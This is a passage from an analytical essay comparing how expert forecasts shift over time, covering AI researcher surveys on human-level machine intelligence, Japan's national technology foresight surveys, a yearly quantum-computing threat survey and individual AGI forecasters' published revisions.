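| Mid-2022 | 2060 | −0.2 | 2164 | +4.7 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | −11 | 2116 | −40 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | −4 | 2098 | −15 |

The last two surveys each came only about 1.2 years after the previous one, which makes their slip rates look dramatic. Over the whole period from 2016 to 2023, the slip rate was −1.9 for HLMI and −2.7 for FAOL. Portfolio says the forecast time until HLMI has fallen from 45 years to 18 since 2016. Of that 27-year drop, 8 years are elapsed time and 19 are revision.

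### Opposite directions between 2016 and 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier and the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 28 years later, although both questions are about machines that can do all human work. Turnover among researchers can't easily explain the difference, because AI Impacts assigns the two questions at random within each sample. A general rise in scepticism should have moved both dates later.

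Chance is a better explanation, because at most 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and only 202 did in 2022. Grace and colleagues report significance tests only for the change between 2022 and 2023. They tested people in the fixed-probabilities framing, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The wait fell by about 38 years for FAOL (confidence interval 13 to 62) and about 12 years for HLMI (8 to 17). If answers varied as much in the earlier surveys, the same comparison between 2016 and 2022 would have a margin of error of nearly 40 years for FAOL, well above the 28-year move.

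The median date for HLMI moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, but a consistent forecaster's date would have moved later over those six years. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and 50% by 2061, so their pooled probability rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year between those dates. Removing the probability they assigned to the years up to 2022 and rescaling the rest puts their median at about 2064. The 2022 respondents were therefore slightly more optimistic than the earlier group would have been if it had learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived.

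### How near tasks slipped while HLMI came closer

The surveys also ask when AI will be able to do narrower tasks, such as assembling any LEGO set from its instructions. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys and later for the other 11. On average, the dates moved 1.0 year earlier, a slip rate of about −0.8. The moves had a standard deviation of 2.0 years, which implies a standard error of about 0.35 years for the average, though Grace and colleagues give 0.18. With either standard error, the average move is unlikely to be due to chance.

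In the longer comparison, however, Grace and colleagues found that forecast dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later and 3 had moved earlier, even though the HLMI date had moved earlier.

Part of the reason is that near dates have little room to move earlier. AI Impacts keeps a task in the survey even if AI may already be able to do it, and respondents answer about years counted from the survey date. Suppose the 2016 respondents expected AI to manage a task by 2021. The pooled date from the 2023 survey can only be later than 2021, even if every respondent thinks AI can already do the task. In practice, this limit doesn't affect a date as distant as 2061.

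Elapsed time also tends to delay near dates more than distant ones. If two forecasts follow gamma curves with shape 2 and medians of 10 and 45 years, seven uneventful years should move the first median 3.6 years later and the second only 1.2 years later. Good news about AI in general could then easily outweigh the delay for HLMI, the more distant date, but not for the task.

The same pattern appears within the HLMI forecast. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. From 2016 to 2023, that year moved two years later while the median moved 14 years earlier. The 2016 respondents had put much of their early probability on years that then passed without HLMI. Rescaling their curve to exclude those years gives a 10% date in the early 2030s, so the 2023 survey's date of 2027 is earlier than the 2016 forecast implies after adjusting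 for elapsed time.

Respondents may also have changed their view of how AI will progress. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the hardest tasks, not on ones like folding laundry. If respondents now expect AI to take over AI research sooner, they might expect the hardest tasks to follow sooner too. The forecasts for individual occupations are slight evidence of this. Compared with 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

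However, answers to a more direct question hardly changed. Respondents judged the argument that AI systems that do nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the typical respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being right. A growing belief in runaway progress is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier HLMI dates.

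### The effect of wording

In 2023, the pooled forecast for HLMI was 34 years away with the fixed-years framing and 17 years away with the fixed-probabilities framing. AI Impacts assigns respondents to framings at random, so the 17-year gap comes from how the question was asked. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the pooled forecast between 2022 and 2023.

The gap between the two framings makes it hard to say when researchers expect HLMI, but it hardly affects the direction or size of the revision, as long as each survey uses the same mix of framings. Grace (2022) reported waits of 46 and 29 years, which are also 17 years apart. Both waits were 12 years shorter in the 2023 survey, so both dates moved about 11 years earlier. The 2023 mix was close to even, with 875 people in the fixed-probabilities framing and 837 in the other. A shift of ten percentage points in that mix would have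 moved the pooled date by nearly two years.

The typical raw answers, which involve no curve fitting or pooling, also support a real shift to earlier dates. The 2023 figures come from Adamczewski, and the 2016 figures are medians for all respondents to that survey.

| HLMI question | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
| Probability within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
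| Probability within 40 years | 30% | 50% |
| Years until 10% likely | 15 | 5 |
| Years until 50% likely | 40 | 20 |
| Years until 90% likely | 100 | 50 |

The typical wait for a 50% chance halved, which moved the date 13 years earlier, from 2056 to 2043. The pooled forecast moved by a similar amount, 14 years, over the same period.

The choice between HLMI and FAOL makes a much larger difference. In 2016, the FAOL date was 75 years later than the HLMI date. The gap was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Even the smallest gap is about three times the total change in the HLMI date since 2016. In the fixed-years framing in 2023, the typical respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, but gave FAOL only a 10% chance within 50 years.

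These answers can't all be right if respondents understood the definitions as written. The 2023 forecasts put HLMI before the automation of surgeons and AI researchers, even though machines that can do every task could do the tasks in those jobs. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs, and they gave very different dates.

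Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extrapolated at the same speed to estimate when it would get there. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question in 2023 and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This gives some support to the earlier date, but an area such as reinforcement learning could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

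Readers mostly see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Someone who learned about the 2022 survey from articles like these would have heard that AI timelines had barely changed since 2016, and would have missed that the FAOL date had moved later.

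### Why one survey has several medians

Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, then taking the median curve instead of averaging the probabilities. For the 2023 survey, this method gives a median year of 2073, while the published HLMI date is 2047. A reader who saw 2047 in one article and 2073 in another might conclude that researchers' timelines had lengthened by 26 years, although no one had changed an answer.

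Smaller differences appear even when the stated method is the same. AI Impacts first published an HLMI date of 2059 for the 2022 survey, based on a wait of 36.6 years, while Grace and colleagues later gave 2060. For the 2016 survey, their paper gives an FAOL date of 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table. Adamczewski reran the 2023 FAOL analysis with new code and got 2110 instead of 2116. Small changes in how analysts clean the answers and fit the curves can change the result.

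The same change in pooled probability moves the 50% date further when the pooled curve is flatter around that date. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. Near the median, a change of one percentage point in pooled probability moves the FAOL date by roughly two to seven years. The HLMI curve is much steeper, reaching 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so the same change moves its date by only a year or two.

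Interpolation between those points, assuming that the probability rises evenly with the logarithm of the wait, implies that the 2023 respondents gave about a 56% chance of FAOL by 2164 and about a 60% chance of HLMI by 2060. The 2022 respondents gave 50% in both cases. The change in probability was therefore probably larger for HLMI, even though its date moved only 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48.

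The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. That is no larger than the difference between the two published results for 2022, so it is best read as no clear change. The move between 2022 and 2023 is far too large for data processing to explain.

### Changed minds or a changed field

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. These events may have persuaded people to expect HLMI sooner, but because each survey used a new sample, the earlier forecasts could also come from newcomers to the field.

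The pooled chance of HLMI by 2060 rose from 50% in 2022 to about 60% in 2023. Because the analysts average probabilities, we can calculate how different newcomers' views would have to be to explain this rise if nobody who stayed in the field changed their mind. If a fifth of the 2023 population was new and replaced people with average views, the newcomers would have had to be certain of HLMI by 2060 (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%). If a third was new, they would have had to give it an 80% chance on average. Turnover in little more than a year is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, and many researchers probably changed their minds.

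The argument is much weaker for the change since 2016. If two-thirds of the 2023 population had joined since then, the newcomers would have needed to give an average of only 65% to produce that change. Turnover on that scale is plausible, because the typical respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

If newcomers brought earlier dates, people who had recently entered the field should expect HLMI sooner than those who had been in it longer. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field on HLMI forecasts in 2023, but they divided only 208 people into four groups, so they could have missed a moderate difference. People who had taken their first degree in Asia again expected HLMI sooner than everyone else, by 11 years, but increasing their share of the sample by ten percentage points would move the pooled date by only about one year.

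The matched panel that AI Impacts contacted in 2022 could give a more direct answer, but the published account of that survey doesn't report the panel's results. Responses from the 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 can't explain the sharp move in 2023, because it came four years after their second answers.

### A wider choice of conferences

AI Impacts also changed whom it invited. In 2022, it wrote to about 4,300 researchers, a random half of those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, in the previous year. In 2023, it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six venues, adding ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. If researchers who published at the new venues expected HLMI sooner, the date could have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

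To check whether inviting researchers from more venues had changed the forecasts, Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who had published only at the new venues. The groups' HLMI dates differed by about a quarter of a year and their FAOL dates by about six years. Since 42% of the people who opened the survey came only from the new venues, including them should have changed the overall HLMI date by about a tenth of a year and the FAOL date by less than three years. The wider invitation therefore explains almost none of the 13-year change in the HLMI date or the 48-year change in the FAOL date.

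The check compares venues within one year, so it can't show whether the authors at the two original conferences had changed since 2022. It also doesn't cover other differences between the surveys. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which could matter when small changes in wording have such large effects. The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023, so the earlier results may leave out more people who lost patience with questions about the distant future.

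Low response rates could also bias the results, but that bias would create a false revision only if it changed between surveys. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In 2023, researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Enthusiasts don't seem to have been heavily overrepresented, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought a great deal about when something like HLMI would arrive.

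The 2024 sample may differ more from earlier ones. The response rate fell to 10%, and according to Portfolio, the analysts kept 1,580 of the 2,052 respondents after removing people invited by mistake. Grace and colleagues list no such step for 2023. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the field's forecast date moved earlier by more than the five-year shift between the last two surveys.

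Repeated surveys of the general public, such as the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey in the United States, are less affected by turnover, because a country's adult population changes far more slowly than a list of conference authors. A sudden shift in a representative public sample would therefore be better evidence that individuals had changed their minds, but weaker evidence about the technology, since most of the public know less about AI research. The public members of the LEAP panel hardly changed their estimates of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026, so large shifts among researchers may not appear in public opinion.

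## Repeated expert surveys on other technologies

Experts on other technologies also revise their forecasts both earlier and later. The Japanese government has surveyed experts about hundreds of technologies roughly every five years since 1971, and some forecast dates have moved later about as fast as time has passed. In a yearly survey on quantum computers that began in 2019, the experts' dates stayed roughly the same for several years and then moved earlier.

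### Japan's national surveys

Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, explains that Japan's expert surveys began when the country was catching up with other industrialized countries and its government wanted to give industry a shared long-term vision. The surveys use the Delphi method, with two rounds, and the published year for each technology is the median of the second-round dates. This is the typical expert's date, which is not quite the same as the year by which the technology has a 50% chance of arriving.

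Experts answered the first five surveys in 1971, 1976, 1982, 1986 and 1991, according to *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992) by the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). NISTEP, a government institute, took over the surveys with the fifth. The first survey had 2,482 respondents and the second had 1,316, so at least 47% of the first group did not answer the second survey. The published forecast dates describe each group as a whole, so the surveys are a repeated cross-section rather than a matched panel.

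The organizers often reworded a topic when they repeated it. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) follows several topics through the first five surveys and marks where the wording stayed the same. The table shows all of the cases with unchanged wording. The cancer topic has two rows because the organizers included it in both the medicine and the life science sections, which produced different dates.

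| Topic | Survey years | First date | Second date | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide emergency medical network | 1971, 1976 | 1986 | 1990 | 0.8 |
| Traffic control for large cities | 1971, 1976 | 1983 | 1996 | 2.6 |
| Measures against the spread of cancer (earlier date) | 1982, 1986 | 1999 | 2002 | 0.8 |
| Measures against the spread of cancer (later date) | 1982, 1986 | 2003 | 2005 | 0.5 |
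| Large, efficient amorphous silicon solar cells | 1986, 1991 | 1998 | 2004 | 1.2 |
| Traffic monitoring and control in urban areas | 1986, 1991 | 1998 | 2003 | 1.0 |

All six dates moved later, with a median slip rate of 0.9. After four or five years, the experts typically thought the technology was still almost as far away as before.

Elapsed time could explain most of this, depending on how the experts spread their probabilities. If years pass and the technology doesn't arrive, that alone produces a slip rate of 0.5 for an even spread, 1 for a constant yearly chance and 2 for the heavy-tailed curve. A gamma curve with shape 2 and a median of 12 to 15 years produces a rate of only 0.3 to 0.4 over five years. The experts gave dates without probabilities, so it is impossible to tell which curve describes their beliefs. Only the first traffic forecast moved later by more than any of these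 curves would produce.

Experts would produce the same pattern if they habitually placed technologies a comfortable number of years away. In the 1991 survey, 80% of topics had dates between 2001 and 2010, 10 to 19 years away. If most topics in every survey are about 15 years away, a topic that the organizers keep repeating will have a slip rate close to 1 unless something distinguishes it from the others.

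The organizers' choice of topics may contribute to this. They want technologies that are neither imminent nor too remote to judge, so they have reason to drop one when it gets close. The remaining topics could then seem to stay about 15 years away even if experts gave sensible dates every time.

### When the wait lasts for decades

The cancer topic has the longest record. In 1976, the experts expected that practical techniques to stop cancers from spreading would exist by 1993. In 1991, the two dates for practical measures were 2007 and 2011. The ninth survey, in 2009, asked about a drug that prevents the spread of cancer, and the experts expected it to be in general clinical use by 2032. If that counts as the same milestone, the expected date moved 39 years later in 33 years, a slip rate of 1.2, and the expected wait grew from 17 years to 23.

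The experts' forecasts over this long period make more sense if decades of failure had taught them that the problem was harder than they first thought. An even spread of probability can't explain them. Someone who in 1976 spread the probability evenly around 1993 would have put all of it before 2010. By 2009, they would have had to expect success within a year, sooner than the experts did, or admit that their original forecast was wrong.

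It is still weak evidence that the experts were too optimistic in 1976. If a technology has a constant yearly chance of arriving and a median wait of 17 years, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after 33 years is 2^(−33/17), or 26%. If the second survey's 656 topics all had similar waits, about 170 would still not have arrived after 33 years even if the experts had judged every yearly chance correctly. An author could therefore easily find a technology whose forecast date keeps moving later.

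The two cancer dates also show roughly how much answers to the same question depend on which field's experts give them. The medicine and life science dates differed by four years in 1982, three years in 1986 and four years in 1991, about as much as many of the forecast dates moved from one survey to the next.

### When the milestone changes too

Longer records are harder to interpret because the milestones change. In 1971, for example, the experts expected solar materials with more than 20% efficiency by 1984, and Yokoo lists this as achieved. The 1976 version of the question kept the efficiency target but also required the price to fall to a thousandth of its level at the time, and the expected date was 1995. Comparing only the dates gives a slip rate of 2.2, but the second question was about a much cheaper product.

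In 1982, the organizers asked about amorphous silicon cells with only 8% efficiency. Experts expected these by 1990, and they also arrived. In 1986, the organizers raised the target to 20% for large cells. By 2009, they no longer specified the material but required the cells to be cheap, and experts expected the technology by 2019 and its general use by 2027. Two of the technologies in this series arrived, but the dates alone make it look as if a single technology was delayed by 40 years.

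Emergency medicine shows how a goal can look delayed even after it has been met. Yokoo considers most of the early aims achieved, but the ninth survey had a new topic about a flexible regional healthcare system, with emergency care as a particular concern. The experts expected this system by 2021. Yokoo explains that similar topics can return when an established system no longer meets society's needs. The later date therefore doesn't mean that the network expected by 1986 was still missing.

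Partial success encourages this kind of rewording, because the organizers can sensibly ask about the rest of the topic next time. The rest is usually harder to achieve. The Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011) reports how many of each survey's topics had come true about 20 years later. Of the first survey's topics, 28% were fully achieved and 36% partly achieved, compared with 10% and 58% for the fifth survey.

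### Achieved topics drop out

Once a technology exists, there is no reason to ask when it will arrive, so the topics left for the next survey are the slower ones. Their forecast dates will tend to move later even if the original forecasts were good.

Suppose experts forecast 100 technologies and correctly judge that each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years. The expected arrival date for each is then 10 years away. After five years, 25 of them have arrived, on average 2.5 years after the first survey, which is 7.5 years earlier than expected. The other 75 are now equally likely to arrive at any time from year 5 to year 20, so their expected date moves from year 10 to year 12.5.

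A second survey would cover only those 75, and all of them would have moved 2.5 years later. An analyst who saw only the repeated topics might conclude that experts are always too optimistic. Including the successes gives a different result:

0.75 × 2.5 − 0.25 × 7.5 = 0.

The average revision is zero, as it should be for consistent forecasters, but only if the analyst counts each achieved topic's arrival date as its final forecast.

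This selection effect and the drift from elapsed time are the same effect. A technology that is still in the second survey hasn't arrived yet, and knowing that moves a consistent forecaster's date later. An analyst who has already compared the revisions with a benchmark for uneventful years would count the same effect twice by subtracting a further amount because achieved topics dropped out.

Yokoo's examples involve another kind of selection, which that benchmark doesn't cover. Yokoo chose the cancer, solar and traffic topics to illustrate technologies still unrealized around 2009, but most of the revisions in the table were made between 1971 and 1991. Technologies that stayed unrealized for decades had probably already met setbacks by the second survey.

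For example, suppose that between two surveys, good news moves the forecasts for 50 of 100 topics five years earlier, and bad news moves the other 50 five years later. After 20 years, 40 of the topics with good news have been achieved, but only 20 of those with bad news. The 40 topics not yet achieved include 10 whose forecasts moved earlier and 30 whose forecasts moved later. Their average revision was 2.5 years later, although the average for all 100 was zero. The slip rates in the table are probably too high for the same reason.

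Many other technologies arrived at least partly ahead of their forecast dates. In Yokoo's account of the first five surveys, experts who looked back after about 20 years judged that 20% to 30% of the topics with dates still in the future had already been at least partly realized. Life science had the most such topics. In the 1991 survey, 46 life science topics had dates after 2010, and 29 of them were at least partly realized by the end of 2009. If an analyst had counted arrival as a final revision, some of these topics would have shown large moves to earlier dates.

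Cloning left the series abruptly. In the sixth survey, the experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Just after they answered, in February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from such a cell. A comparison of repeated forecasts would leave out this forecast, which was 18 years too late, because nobody needed to make it again.

Some of the missing topics were dropped because nobody wanted the technology any more. Experts blamed the arrival of an alternative technology for about 30% of the unrealized topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. One of these was a worldwide telephone network called ISDN, which the experts had expected by 2004. If the organizers had kept asking about these technologies, many of the dates would have moved far into the future or become "never". Dropping obsolete topics therefore hides revisions to later dates, just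 as dropping achieved topics hides revisions to earlier dates. The net effect is unknown without a list of every original topic and what happened to it.

The forecasts can also influence what happens. According to Cuhls, Japanese ministries responded to the survey results in 1972 by signaling to companies that they should bet on the fax machine. Governments can also stop supporting a technology after a survey. An expert who then gives a later date may be responding to the funding cut rather than correcting a mistake about the science.

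### Topics that moved apart

Some forecast dates in the Japanese series also moved earlier. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) has a section on topics whose dates had moved earlier or later since the fifth survey. A follow-up during the COVID-19 pandemic provides clearer evidence, because the organizers asked again about many topics after a short gap.

The news article *科学技術予測コロナで変化 感染症対応課題の重要度上昇* (2021) reports that in September 2020 NISTEP surveyed 1,363 experts about 279 of the 702 topics in its eleventh survey, which it had published ten months earlier. In NISTEP's report on the follow-up, *コロナ禍を経た科学技術の未来*, dates that were originally early tended to move earlier, and those that were originally late tended to move later.

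Regression to the mean would have pulled the early and late dates closer together, so it can't explain why they diverged. The real divergence may have been larger than the measured one.

The pandemic made technologies for managing health crises, automating work and communicating online more urgent, which plausibly explains why their dates moved earlier. Dates for some topics in energy conversion, space, the deep sea, advanced materials and measurement moved later. NISTEP's summary doesn't include the average change in years, so it provides no slip rate to compare with the other surveys. It also doesn't establish whether the same experts answered both times, so some of the difference could come from a change of respondents.

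Experts can give later dates when asked again within the same survey, even without new developments. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* compares the first and second rounds of the tenth survey, which the same experts answered. The forecast dates for about 20% of the topics moved later by two or three years. These changes came from second thoughts or from seeing the group's answers, and they were as large as some of the moves between surveys in the table. Comparisons between surveys should therefore use the final answers from each.

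### A yearly survey about quantum computers

The quantum survey is closer to the AI surveys because it repeats one question about one milestone. Mosca and Piani (2024) report the sixth year of results in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*. They ask specialists how likely someone is to build a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. Such a machine could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption.

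The experts choose a range of probabilities for 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years ahead. The lowest range is below 1% and the highest is above 99%, but the middle one runs from 30% to 70%. Mosca and Piani therefore calculate two averages, one using the bottom of each person's range and one using the top. In 2024, 32 experts answered, and the two averages for the chance within ten years were 19% and 34%.

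Fourteen of those experts (44%) had answered every year since 2019, which makes them a small matched panel. Mosca and Piani compared forecasts for the same calendar year, such as a ten-year forecast from 2019 and a five-year forecast from 2024. The forecasts were roughly compatible for all respondents and more so for the 14 regulars. The regulars' slip rate was therefore probably close to 0, although the broad ranges could hide a shift of a year or two. They seem to have raised their probabilities as the milestone came closer, instead of giving the same answers every year.

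Elapsed time alone should produce a slip rate about this low. In 2024 the average forecast chance of success within five years was only about 5% to 14%, so a consistent forecaster would revise little after five years without success. Removing that probability from the 2024 curves and rescaling the rest moves the median 0.6 to 1.3 years later, a slip rate between 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasts for the Japanese topics in the table slipped several times faster, but those topics were chosen partly for their delays.

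The whole group's forecasts varied more. According to Ivezic's (2026) account of the seventh report, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, experts gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s in the 2019 to 2021 surveys than in those of 2022 and 2023. Mosca and Piani attributed the dip to a reassessment after the pandemic, when venture capital had become scarcer and some research had paused. Forecasts moved earlier again in 2025.

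### Higher probabilities with unchanged dates

Increases in this survey's headline figures can misleadingly look like a move to earlier dates, because "within ten years" refers to a later year each time. In Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, the upper average for ten years rose from 31% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, and the one for five years rose from 11% to 14%.

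But the 2023 figures were 11% by 2028 and 31% by 2033. A straight line between them gives 15% by 2029, and the 2024 respondents gave 14% by then, so the forecast had shifted only slightly later. The five-year probability rose because the period ended a year later.

The later end date explains only part of the next increase. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, based on 26 experts, gives an average chance of 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15 years. The 2024 answers already implied about 23% to 40% by 2035, so roughly two-fifths of the rise in the ten-year figures came from the later end date, and the rest was a revision.

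It is possible to turn these averages into approximate median years by drawing straight lines between the periods.

| Average used | Median wait in 2024 | Median wait in 2025 | Change in the date | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of each range | 12.8 years | 10.2 years | 1.6 years earlier | −1.6 |
| Bottom of each range | 17.6 years | 14.8 years | 1.8 years earlier | −1.8 |

These slip rates are based on the assumption that the surveys were one year apart. They cover all respondents to each survey, so the data are a repeated cross-section in which some people answered more than once.

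Ivezic reports that the experts justified their earlier timelines by pointing to Google's Willow chip, which showed that correcting errors can make quantum memory more reliable, and to an estimate by the researcher Craig Gidney. In May 2025, Gidney estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than one million physical quantum bits, the basic units of a quantum computer, down from an estimate of 20 million in 2019. This reduced how much the hardware still had to improve, even if the hardware itself had made no progress.

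Changes in who responded could also have had a large effect. The number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. As an extreme case, suppose the six experts who gave the lowest ten-year probabilities in 2024 had left, and nobody else had joined or left. Based on the published counts, the upper average would have risen from 34% to 42% without anyone changing their mind. Moving the end date a year later would have added about six points, bringing the average to 48%, close to the 49% that Mosca and Piani found.

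Those exact six people probably didn't leave, but the example shows that a small group's average is weak evidence of how individuals revised their estimates. The wide ranges add to the problem, because one expert's switch from "below 30%" to "about 50%" raises that person's upper value from 30% to 70% and the average of 26 people by 1.5 points. Mosca and Piani note that someone whose real estimate is between 25% and 35% could reasonably choose either range. Six such switches in the same direction would account for the nine points that the later end date leaves unexplained. Comparing only the experts who answered in both years would remove the effect of dropout, but not that of the wide ranges.

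Mosca and Piani also point out that better understanding can make an expert more confident that the machine will eventually exist but less hopeful that it will exist soon. The 10% date would then move later and the 90% date earlier. The median alone would not show this, and it might not change at all.

### How AI compares

AI dates have had more extreme slip rates than either of these series. The matched panel of AI researchers had a rate of about 4.2 between 2016 and 2019, and the surveys with new samples had a rate of −11 for HLMI between 2022 and 2023. However, the first forecasts for HLMI were several decades out, whereas those for most of the other technologies were only 10 to 20 years out. A change of opinion that moves a near date by two years could easily move a distant one by six.

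The change in the number of years remaining, as a share of the original wait, allows a fairer comparison.

| Forecast | Years between surveys | Wait at first survey | Wait at second survey | Change in the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese city traffic control, 1971–1976 | 5 | 12 | 20 | +67% |
| HLMI, matched panel, 2016–2019 | 3.35 | 46 | 57 | +24% |
| Japanese solar cells, 1986–1991 | 5 | 12 | 13 | +8% |
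| Japanese emergency network, 1971–1976 | 5 | 15 | 14 | −7% |
| Quantum computer, upper average, 2024–2025 | 1 | 12.8 | 10.2 | −20% |
| HLMI, new samples, 2023–2024 | 1.2 | 24 | 18 | −25% |
| HLMI, new samples, 2022–2023 | 1.2 | 38 | 24 | −37% |

On this measure, the AI panel's move later between 2016 and 2019 is not exceptional, since the wait for traffic control grew by much more. The HLMI wait fell more between 2022 and 2023 than any other wait here, but in the following survey it fell only slightly more than the wait for quantum computers. Experts have also made large moves earlier in another field where they have seen rapid progress. We can't tell from the Japanese topics how common such moves are across technology as a whole, because the topics with the best news are the most likely to have dropped out.

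## Published revisions by individual forecasters and forecasting platforms

Surveys rarely record why people change their answers, and they miss any change that reverses before the next survey. Some forecasters fill both gaps by publishing their dates several times a year and giving reasons. One of the most detailed records comes from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have since moved their dates later, then earlier, then much earlier.

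### The year in the title

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely, though many readers took it as their forecast. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). Other authors had later medians. The group kept 2027 partly because rewriting the story would have been annoying.

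A median is usually later than a mode because a wait can turn out far longer than expected but can't be shorter than zero. For example, a gamma curve with shape 2 that peaks two years from now has its median 3.4 years from now. In April 2025, that would have put the mode in 2027 and the median in late 2028.

News articles in the following winter reported that Kokotajlo had delayed the forecast. AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several articles had compared the old mode with a new median or with the output of a new model. Some had also presented a date based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The dates had moved later, as the articles reported, but comparing the medians shows the change more clearly.

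| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

These dates are for AGI, which the two now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years that the AI Futures Project reported that month.

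Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved about 2.5 years later and Lifland's about 3.5 years later, slip rates of about 3.3 and 4.7. Elapsed time explains little of this, because on the gamma curve above, nine months without the event would have moved the median only about 0.2 years later. Both dates then moved 1.5 years earlier in about three months, a slip rate of around −6.

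A survey of Kokotajlo and Lifland only in April 2025 and April 2026 would have shown Kokotajlo's date moving one year later and Lifland's two years later, but would have missed the reversal in between.

The older entries in such a record are less reliable. The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's 2018 median as roughly 2070, but this was reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040. That 30% implies a median of about 2052 under a gamma curve with shape 2, 2061 under a constant yearly chance, or 2069 under the heavy-tailed curve used earlier. Kokotajlo's move from 2070 to 2050 by early 2020 could therefore be much larger or smaller than it looks.

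### New evidence and new models

Forecasters attributed several revisions at least partly to changes in method. Lifland moved from 2033 to 2035 in November 2025 because of early results from a new forecasting model. The move from 2031 to 2033 a few months earlier came from both corrections to the previous model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed about the gaps between passing benchmarks and doing real work, but suspected that a recent slowdown in progress had made the argument more convincing.

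In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts for a nearer milestone, Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both relied on time horizons, the evaluation group METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a human. New models had continued a fast trend, and a new version of METR's measure showed faster growth. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5.

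Impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of tasks that an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one. That removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings in task length. At four months per doubling, the change accounts for about six months, or roughly a third of the whole revision. So even a revision prompted by a new AI model can depend heavily on a judgment about what the milestone requires.

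In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to date the Automated Coder, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simplest uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The calculation is

log₂ ((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

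which gives a date of about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Kokotajlo derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

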